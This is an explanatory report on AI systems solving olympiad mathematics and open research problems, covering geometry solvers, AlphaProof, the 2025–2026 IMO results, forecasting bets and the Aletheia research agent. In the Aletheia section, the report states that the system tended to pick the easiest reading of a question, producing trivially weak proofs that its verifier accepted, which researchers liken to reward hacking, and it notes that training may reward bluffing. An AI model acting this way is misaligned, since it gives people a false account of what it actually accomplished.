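In December 2025, Duan, Liang and colleagues replaced the neural network with random guessing in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their program added random points, ran a deduction engine, and tried different points if the engine failed. It solved 25 of the 30 problems on a 64-core machine with no graphics processor. They also found a false step in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which lowers AlphaGeometry's score to 24. The random method could make thousands of attempts because the new engine averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's engine.

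The full system, HAGeo, also adds some points at random but prefers those with special properties, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that falls on a circle. It finds these by calculating coordinates. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30, and an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a small language model trained on 100,000 synthetic problems, a thousandth of the number used to train AlphaGeometry. Together with a symbolic solver, it solved 22.

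| Method | What chooses the new points | Solved, out of 30 | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction rules | Nothing | 7 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Deduction and algebra | Nothing | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method, second test | Not needed | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Deduction and algebra, with hints | Human-written rules | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method, deduction and algebra | Not needed | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
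| AlphaGeometry | Neural network | 24 (25 as first reported) | Duan and colleagues |
| Random points, faster engine | Chance | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | Geometric rules of thumb and chance | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Several neural networks | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |

On these 30 problems, which are fairly easy, a better engine helped about as much as all of AlphaGeometry's training. Duan and colleagues collected 409 more olympiad geometry problems, rated from 1 to 7 for difficulty, and gave the random method 2,048 attempts at each. It solved 204, more than AlphaGeometry's 177, although they had to limit AlphaGeometry's search to fit the same machine and time. Quadrupling the random attempts to 8,192 added only 14 problems. Of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher, the random method solved 3 even with 8,192 attempts, and HAGeo solved 9. Random search is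 therefore a good explanation for medal-level scores on the 30 problems, but not for success on the hardest geometry.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

Outside geometry, there is no short list of rules that a program can try exhaustively. DeepMind's AlphaProof works in Lean, where each step of a proof is a command, called a tactic, that changes what remains to be proved. To show that there is always a prime number larger than n, a first tactic might name p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The number of possible tactics at each step is effectively unlimited. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof narrows them down. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof, proposes tactics, and estimates how many steps are left. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero's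 then explores the proposals. When a tactic splits the goal into parts that all need proof, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because the attempt fails if any part can't be proved.

The network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. After that it learned from its own proofs, in a search-and-train loop like AlphaZero's. The loop needed many problems, but people had written few in Lean, so DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each.

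In a test shortly before the 2024 contest, the translator's first attempt was correct for 60 percent of 50 representative IMO problems. Mistranslated problems were still useful for training, because they were mathematical statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. Lean checked every result. The training software favoured statements that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts and allowed more search for those it kept failing, which roughly ordered the statements by difficulty.

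AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and translating the problems took about 100,000 more. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of past IMO problems outside geometry with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that level even with vastly more search, which is stronger evidence that learning mattered than anything in the geometry results.

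For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem itself. Gemini and some simpler programs write hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. AlphaProof then runs its training loop on the variants and the original together until it finds a proof. Hubert and colleagues measured what extra compute achieved on 258 past IMO problems:

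| Compute per problem | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% |

With 360,000 times its smallest computing budget, AlphaProof solved less than twice as many problems. At that largest budget, it solved about three-quarters of the number theory and algebra problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

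Before AlphaProof attempted the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, which took more than a day for one of the combinatorics problems. Some problems also asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1 asked for every real number α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. The guess "all integers" fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. Gemini produced 500 guesses for each problem of this kind, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong guesses for Problem 1 and 98 percent for Problem 2, but only 7 percent for Problem 6.

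This part of the process was close to brute force, but finding the proofs was not. AlphaProof proved the answers to Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of training on variants of each. Only five human contestants had solved Problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. They solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the four proofs by IMO rules and gave them all full marks. The total of 28 points was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold.

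### Gold in ordinary language, 2025

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold-medal level with 35 points, solving five of the six problems within the contest's time limits. Their models wrote proofs in English, and nobody translated the problems into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, whereas Google's score was officially certified. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the graders found Google's solutions clear and mostly easy to follow, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

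Both companies presented the result as a success for general methods. Alexander Wei, who announced it for OpenAI, attributed it to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to giving the model more compute while it worked on a problem, rather than to a narrow method built for the task. His colleague Noam Brown said that the model thought for hours, whereas o1 had thought for seconds. Google's Thang Luong and Edward Lockhart said that their model, Gemini Deep Think, explored several lines of thought in parallel and combined them before answering. They acknowledged that Google had also given the model a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on approaching the IMO.

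Models that the public could use did much worse. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions soon after they take place, found that all of them scored below 40 percent (under 17 points) on the same six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and described Deep Think's gold as fulfilling potential already visible in models earlier that year. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang supported this view with a system that used only publicly available models and reached gold-medal level by repeatedly checking and revising its proofs. So a large part of the gap between those models and a gold medal came from how little their proofs were checked and rewritten.

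### Perfect scores, 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced scores of 42 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Xiaohongshu used a language model called dots-note-3.0, and Huawei used a system called Celia. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reported that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42.

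Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, separately gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and said that all four scored 42. IMO graders did not award those scores, so they are weaker evidence than the official ones. A stricter evaluation supports part of his claim. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gave five models the same problems, with seven points for a complete proof and none if an essential step was missing. Other AI models audited the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems.

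The same evaluation shows that extra search can improve a fixed model's results. AutoFyn is software that has a model work on a problem for longer without retraining it. GLM 5.2, a weaker model, scored 20.7 points with its developer's own software and 32.0 with AutoFyn. But models below the frontier failed to solve Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. The extra search helped them make fuller use of the abilities they already had, but it did not lead them to a proof, which Claude Fable 5 found in both setups that the report compares.

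*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of the chipmaker NVIDIA's official entry, which scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. The system worked entirely in ordinary language, without Lean or other tools. It used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the standard release, one trained on worked proofs, and one given extra reinforcement learning. Together, the three versions wrote 384 proofs for each problem. Two of them then judged each proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgements. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best, added the judges' criticisms, and asked for 192 revised proofs. It could repeat this for up to eight rounds.

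The system found complete proofs of Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 within 76 minutes. It spent the rest of the four and a half hours on Problems 3 and 6, but its best proofs were worth only one point each. NVIDIA left the search running, and after nearly eight and a half hours it produced a proof of Problem 6 that independent mathematicians thought was worth 4 points. Its proof of Problem 3 didn't improve.

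Moshkov and colleagues also tested whether more attempts or more varied ones helped more, on 30 development problems worth 210 points. With 128 first-round attempts per problem, the reinforcement-learning version scored 135 points, and doubling the attempts raised that to 139. Using about the same extra compute instead for 64 attempts by the version trained on worked proofs raised the total to 159. Trying again soon stops helping because a model tends to fail on the same problems each time, whereas training it differently changed which problems it could solve.

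Without Lean, the system also relied on models to recognise a good proof. The rule requiring 16 unanimous judgements was deliberately strict. On a test set weighted towards difficult cases, it rejected 81 percent of the correct proofs and accepted about 1 percent of the incorrect ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 judgements raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17 percent. Even the strict rule accepted a proof that a counterexample refutes. Moshkov and colleagues collected 24 judgements of that proof from all three versions, and every one gave it full marks.

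AI graders do well on many proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report on MathArena, found that automated and human graders agreed on the score for almost every solution from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. But in NVIDIA's IMO entry, both the system's own judges and a separate panel of models from other companies gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, the two the system failed to solve. This is a reason to be cautious about scores from AI graders alone, particularly on the hardest problems.

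Formal proof had kept pace. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that solved formal versions of all six 2026 problems. It also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the main North American undergraduate contest. AlphaProof had solved 56 percent of the 189 it was tested on, using 500 TPU-days per problem.

### Time, cost and human effort

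| Entry | Score | Time | Work by people on the problems | What checked proofs during the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 28 | Up to three days per problem | Translation into formal languages | Lean and a geometry engine |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | 35 each | Contest time | None | No formal proof checker |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | 30 | 100 minutes for the proofs it submitted | None | Two versions of its own model |
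| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 42 each | Within a set limit | None | Not published |

Compute is harder to compare, because OpenAI and Google did not publish how much they used for their 2025 entries. NVIDIA's system used about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 200 GPU-days, on all six problems, which would cost about $24,000 at an assumed rental price of $5 per GPU-hour. AlphaProof's largest test budget was 500 TPU-days for a single problem. The GPU is the more powerful chip, so the difference in compute is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still large. NVIDIA's system found its proof of Problem 1 after 12 GPU-hours, but needed more than 2,100 for its partial solution to Problem 6.

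People also supplied fewer of the proofs used for training. AlphaProof had learned partly from human proofs in Lean. NVIDIA trained one version of its model on about 415,000 examples that another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had written while attempting and judging nearly 16,000 problems. People still supplied the problems, many from an online forum for competition mathematics, and an olympiad author worked with NVIDIA on 200 new ones for testing. People also built the systems and, in the official contest, decided which proofs were right.

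## What does olympiad success show about the road to general intelligence?

AI systems can now solve a whole olympiad paper, and people disagree about what this shows. A result supports one theory over another only to the extent that the first made the result more likely. Optimists think that search and scaling lead all the way to general intelligence, while sceptics think that they stall wherever right answers are hard to recognise. Both could have expected machines to win at olympiad mathematics, where right answers are fairly easy to recognise. If an optimist had put the chance at 80 percent and a sceptic at 60, the win would shift the odds only slightly in the optimist's favour, by a factor of 80/60, or about 1.33.

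Forecasters seldom write down such numbers in advance, but Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano also wrote down how he would change his mind if he lost.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had competed at the 2008 IMO, expects progress in AI to be fairly continuous. In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he said that giant jumps surprise him in fields where many people are making slow, steady progress, and that valuable problems generally attract many people. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence might well come from a line of research that few people had pursued. They looked for events that were more likely on one view than on the other, and found few. Very fast economic growth before superhuman AI arrives would support Christiano's view, and an early win for machines at the IMO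 would support Yudkowsky's.

Christiano first put the chance of a gold medal by 2024 at about 1 percent. The forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8 percent for 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent by the end of 2025. Christiano then read the problems from ten past olympiads and imagined a very impressive theorem prover attempting them. He thought it would probably miss gold in four years, might just manage it in another four, and had a realistic chance in two. Solving four of the six problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered, so he raised his estimate to 8 percent.

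In February 2022, after OpenAI had built a program that solved two IMO problems, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, with credibility as the stake. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would reach a gold-medal score, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

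Christiano separately forecast a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the "hardest problem" in one of those years. This meant Problem 6, with two exceptions. Problem 3 counted instead if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics.

AlphaProof's silver-level score in 2024 changed nothing, because Christiano had said that he would not update on silver or bronze. It didn't meet the hardest-problem clause either. Because Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, the clause applied to Problem 3, which AlphaProof failed, and not to Problem 6, which it solved. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano ruled that only the 2025 paper could still settle the bet, in a post on the page of Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A newer model tested on the 2024 paper might have been trained on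 the answers.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points within the time limits, enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, and the market paid out. The hardest problem that year was Problem 6, in combinatorics, and neither model found the right answer. AFP reported the first perfect scores in July 2026, one olympiad after the clause's deadline.

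One comment on Christiano's 2022 post has held up very well. The commenter, a former IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of another elite contest, warned that winning gold would be much easier for machines than solving the hardest problem. They thought a specialised AI might score 35 points on a paper like the one from 2015 while being nowhere near able to solve a combinatorial Problem 6.

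### What one bit is worth

Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit for winning. A bit is a factor of two, which here is the ratio of Yudkowsky's 16 percent forecast to Christiano's 8 percent. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much, at 67 percent to 33. Someone who had leaned 90 to 10 towards Christiano would end up at about 82 to 18. If no machine had won, Christiano would have gained only a factor of 92/84, or 1.1, which is about an eighth of a bit, because both men expected the machines to fail.

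Even one bit may overstate the evidence. One commenter suggested a factor of 1.05 rather than 2, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, which is imperfect evidence about their broader views. Another commenter had forecast 30 percent, based only on an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, that commenter gained nearly as much on Yudkowsky (30/16, or 1.9) as Yudkowsky gained on Christiano, without offering any theory of intelligence.

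The number of such events people bet on also matters. Someone who names enough unlikely events will eventually be right about one, and that win looks more impressive than it is if nobody counts the events that didn't happen. Christiano gave an example with eight questions on which he said 4 percent and Yudkowsky said 12 percent. If none of the events happened, Christiano would gain a factor of two. If one did, Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5.

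Christiano also said roughly how a gold medal would change his expectations about hard takeoff and about the chance of AI powerful enough to transform the world by 2040. Hard takeoff is a very rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond people.

| Claim | Before | After a gold medal | Factor by which the odds rise | After no gold medal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2.0 | 23.7% |
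| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28.3% |

The last two columns follow from his own figures and his 8 percent forecast. For example, his odds doubled from 25:75 to 40:60, so he was in effect saying that an early gold medal was twice as likely if powerful AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't.

He thought a win would be poor evidence about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were both optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It would hardly test whether people can extrapolate trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It also would not show that progress in crowded fields comes in jumps, because few people had worked on theorem proving.

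The point about crowded fields matters more now than when he made it, because the 2025 medals came from reasoning models, which by then were among the main projects of the largest AI companies. Fast progress in a field with that much money behind it fits Christiano's picture reasonably well. The medals therefore seem to be a stronger reason to raise his estimate of powerful AI by 2040 than to raise his estimate of hard takeoff.

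### The same argument about Go

Yudkowsky had already made a similar inference from the game of Go. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson on whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky calls "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected capable AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which different companies would build and sell to each other, so no laboratory could get far ahead.

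Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. The program learned Go from the rules alone and played better without the centuries of human knowledge about the game. A single laboratory had built it from a few general parts. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, with no AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

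Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. Hanson could still argue that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly. Yudkowsky wanted that assumption written down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about how fast one system's abilities could grow relative to everyone else's, over a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He said computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and the hard part is managing that complexity. He had made a related argument about an earlier success in Go. In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson acknowledged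 that large single advances happen, but said they are rare and most of the value comes from many small ones. He thought people should learn how complex a broad intelligence has to be by looking at systems that really are broad, and the human brain was arguably the only one available.

Hanson was mostly right about what AlphaGo Zero showed. If simple tools appear from time to time, one more is not very surprising. But a commenter who found Hanson's view more convincing said it would support Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept getting more capable without getting more complex.

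Olympiad mathematics since 2024 is a small example of this. Google went from two specialised systems and human translators in 2024 to a single language model working in English in 2025. Language models can also write software and answer questions on almost any subject, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. So the 2025 medals are better evidence against Hanson's view than AlphaGo Zero was.

### How surprising was the gold medal?

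How much the gold medal should have changed people's minds depends on what they expected, and expectations shifted a lot in four years. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's result, predicted that models would score 30 percent on MATH, a set of easier competition problems, in July 2025. He thought everyone else was too optimistic, as he recalled in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). The medal showed that anyone who expected such slow progress in mathematics was badly wrong.

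By 2025 it was much less of one. At one point before the contest, the price on Manifold implied an 85 percent chance. According to one trader, it was about 50 percent a week before the announcement, then fell to 26 because nobody had heard of a company making an attempt.

Some people argued afterwards that a simple trend had predicted the medal. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its estimate for OpenAI's o3 was 20 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* (2025) assumes that this time doubles every three months. It counts nine months of progress, three since o3's release and six because laboratories have better models than they release. This gives 160 minutes, well over the 90 that contestants have per problem.

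Someone immediately objected that this was hindsight, and the arithmetic supports the objection. If the doubling time is four months, the usual figure for recent models, the estimate is 95 minutes. Also removing the six-month allowance reduces it to 34 minutes. The trend made a gold medal plausible, but a medal looks likely only under favourable assumptions.

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), published shortly before the contest, gave AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of winning gold if Google entered it. Epoch AI expected nearly any such win to come from grinding through problems in ways that would teach observers little. Its example was AlphaProof's 2024 proof of Problem 6, which applied the given property repeatedly in a long case-by-case analysis and resembled none of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. For 2025, Epoch AI gave only a 5 percent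 chance that a language model would find a truly creative solution, or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6.

Language models did solve Problem 3, so the event given a 5 percent chance happened. Yet Epoch AI concluded a few weeks later that the contest had taught observers little. Epoch AI relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Problem 3 is normally one of the two hard problems, but in 2025 it was rated only 25, and it becomes manageable once the solver substitutes prime numbers into the given condition. Problem 6 was rated 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000. Google's Deep Think model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Because the 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, the models had no chance to show a moderate advance.

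People tend to call a problem easy once a machine has solved it. Chen's ratings partly guard against this because they reflect how hard the problems are for people. But the explanation only works while systems leave some problems unsolved. In 2026 several systems scored 42 out of 42, which left no unsolved problem to show the limits of what they could do.

Epoch AI thought the 2025 result showed something about reliability. Each company's model had one submission and no automatic checker, and produced five proofs without a logical gap. In many other kinds of work, too, no program can check the result, but experts can generally recognize a good one.

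### Is it only brute force made efficient?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on the theory of AI alignment, have argued on LessWrong about how far guided search can go. In a 2025 exchange, they discussed AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic score determines which to keep. AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. This did not surprise Demski, who wrote that language models can improve brute-force search by concentrating probability on promising candidates. But Demski also wrote that it was unclear how far that would lead, and that AlphaEvolve did not settle the disagreement.

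Benson-Tilsen expected large gains on anything "algebraic", roughly the part of a problem that is left once someone has the right concepts and only has to work through the consequences. Benson-Tilsen thought such gains were weak evidence about general intelligence, and that a machine producing new mathematical concepts that mathematicians found interesting and built on would be strong evidence.

A hypothetical example shows why both positions are reasonable. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps, with 100 things to try at each step. Blind search faces 10⁸⁰ possibilities. A model that narrows each step to an average of 1.5 options leaves about 11 million, so more efficient brute force can make an impossible search feasible. But on a proof of 400 steps, the same model faces about 10⁷⁰ possibilities. It could still succeed if it split the proof into ten lemmas of 40 steps each and proved them separately,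 but it would have to think of the lemmas first. Finding good intermediate ideas is much of what Benson-Tilsen means by coming up with concepts.

The olympiad tests this only a little. A former member of the South Korean team, commenting on an earlier bet about the same event, pointed out that the intended solutions fit on about a page. Contestants also know that each statement they are asked to prove is true, but this advantage is smaller than it sounds, since a machine can try to prove and disprove a statement in parallel with about twice the computation. The supply of practice material, which few areas of research can match, probably helps more. Many countries publish decades of olympiad problems, and well-prepared contestants often recognise one or two problems on a new paper as similar to something they have seen.

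A LessWrong commenter argued the opposite after the 2025 results. In the commenter's view, olympiad problems are close to the limit of human ability, the techniques cover a reasonably general field, and the grading of written proofs is somewhat vague. Most technical problems share these features, so similar training should work on them without much larger models. The main thing still missing would be the ability to keep learning over a long project.

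Benson-Tilsen objected to the word "general". A system that can do half of a field's work may be competent in that half and incompetent in the rest. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and one could also describe evolution as self-play, but evolution's version was far richer, so success with the simple version doesn't mean the rest is close. Another participant thought that efficient learning over a lifetime sounded a lot like AGI, which makes it odd to call it the last missing piece.

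The optimistic commenter was right that vague grading matters, and this part of the argument has held up best. Benson-Tilsen's objection is strongest in fields with kinds of work that nobody has yet turned into training problems.

### Skill, transfer and the rest of the argument

Olympiad mathematics leaves little doubt about the first step in the argument for self-improvement, that AI can become skilled at tasks whose answers can be checked. It bears less on whether that skill transfers to work that is harder to check. If AlphaProof had won gold, a sceptic could have grouped it with AlphaGo as a specialised program with a perfect checker. The models that did win gold wrote their proofs in English, which shows that machines can do well even when a computer can't check every step. Still, short proofs are easier to judge than research plans, because mathematicians almost always agree on whether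 a short proof is valid, while AI researchers agree much less on which project is worth a month of computing time.

The other common reason for caution was that research takes much longer than contest problems. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, in a comment reposted by Willison (2025), noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the obstacles, though he thought some or all of them might be solved soon.

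In a 2023 discussion of IMO forecasts, Christiano described the contest as significantly easier than research, but not very far from the work that scientists need to do to be productive. He wrote that he would be surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute, or equivalent gains in algorithms, could not close the gap between an IMO gold medal and AI that transforms research and development. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, that increase would take three or four years, which would put it in 2028 or 2029. But Christiano's view was conditional on someone also making a comparable effort to build data and feedback for each kind of research task, which more compute doesn't automatically provide.

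The medal is hardly evidence about whether AI systems will be put to work on AI research, or whether the gains would compound, because people chose the methods, trained the models and decided how to use them. Yudkowsky similarly observed in 2017 that Go capabilities had shot up without any self-improvement. That is a reason to take fast progress seriously, but it also makes fast progress weaker evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because people with enough compute can produce gains just as fast.

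Yudkowsky had revised his view along these lines by 2021. He said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than he was, and that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise. He could now imagine people scaling AI to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement. He therefore found it more plausible that the world might spend some time with such systems before any foom began, though he wasn't sure that this would help.

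Christiano conceded the bet but does not appear to have published new probabilities. One reader who followed the forecasts to the end admitted to having lost track of the models of the world behind the disagreement. Hanson had asked for a different kind of evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his mind, and he suggested measuring AI progress by tracking the automation of American jobs.

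## Does skill at checkable problems carry over to open-ended work?

An olympiad problem resembles thousands of earlier ones, and a competent grader can tell whether a solution is right. Open-ended work lacks both advantages. AI systems have done well on unfamiliar problems, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, as long as the answer could be checked. There is much less evidence that they do well at work such as choosing a research question or judging whether an experiment has answered it.

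### From contests to research mathematics

Google DeepMind built Aletheia, a research agent for mathematics, on the version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal level in 2025. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes its three parts, each of which calls a Gemini model separately. A generator writes a solution in ordinary language, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser repairs them. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts a solution or the system reaches a preset limit and returns nothing.

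The verifier sees the finished solution but not the reasoning that led to it. Feng and colleagues found that a model shown only the solution notices flaws it missed while writing. They suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

Feng and colleagues settled on this design after testing how much extra compute would improve Deep Think's results. Deep Think explores several ideas in parallel, so they could vary the compute it used on each problem, and human experts graded one attempt at each setting. On 30 olympiad-level problems, the score rose substantially as compute grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. On PhD-level exercises it rose in a similar way, but accuracy was much lower, and mathematicians reported that mistakes and hallucinations made the model ineffective on longer arguments. Feng and colleagues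 concluded that more compute per problem would not be enough.

Two other changes helped more. A model trained by January 2026 needed about a hundredth of the compute to reach the same olympiad scores. With Aletheia's loop added, that model beat Deep Think at every level of compute tested and scored 93 percent on the olympiad set. Aletheia offered solutions to fewer than 60 percent of the PhD-level exercises, and more than 82 percent of those solutions were right, so it solved about half of the exercises.

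In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia, with an older model, on 700 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open.

| Outcome | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia's own verifier accepted | 212 |
| Solutions that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
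| Correct, and an answer to what Erdős meant | 13 |
| Of those 13, at least partly new | 4 |

Aletheia's verifier had accepted all 137 flawed solutions. The other 50 failures were valid proofs of statements that Erdős hadn't intended, often ones so weak that the proofs were trivial. Feng and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, because the system tended to choose the reading of a question that was easiest to answer. A proof checker such as Lean would not have caught these failures, because the logic was sound. Of the 13 good answers, nine were already in the published literature, and the experts judged that none of the four new ones deserved a research paper on its own. Feng and colleagues concluded that many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure.

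Aletheia did better with a newer model on FirstProof, ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research without yet publishing the solutions. It had a week and no human help. In the better of two runs, most of the experts consulted judged its answers to six of the ten problems correct, though the vote on one was five to two. Aletheia returned nothing for the other four. One of the six had appeared in a book as an open problem, and Feng and colleagues would have published Aletheia's solution if mathematicians had not found another one first. That solution took about ten times more compute than anything Aletheia had done before.

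A few results were of research quality. Aletheia calculated a family of constants in arithmetic geometry without human intervention, using techniques from a field that the mathematicians who had posed the question did not know well. In a project on interacting particles, it supplied the overall strategy and two mathematicians worked out the rigorous proof, the reverse of the usual division of labour. But Feng and colleagues stress that successes were rare, and attribute them more to clever manipulation and very broad knowledge than to what mathematicians would call creativity.

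### The proofs of autumn 2026

In March 2026 the same team wrote that AI had not autonomously produced any result close to the standard of the top five mathematics journals. Within nine months, AI had settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below any given size is always close to the standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language.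 Members of the Lean community confirmed it the next day. The proof also establishes a more general version of the hypothesis.

Alpöge's own account is the best evidence about who did what. In the letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he describes two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting. He steered Claude towards the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem, and Claude then went far beyond him. For example, Claude suggested repeating a construction called a theta lift √X times for a sum of length X, an idea that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

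The work took about six weeks, and Alpöge did not yet understand all of the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted to a limited mastery of some of the mathematics. So the work falls between autonomous research and a calculation handed to a computer, since a person chose the direction and the AI did much of the technical invention.

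OpenAI's October proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists also depended on people's earlier ideas. This theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that, without matter particles, it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", remains open. A committee of five outside experts accepted the computer-checked proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but complained that the human work it rests on was not properly credited.

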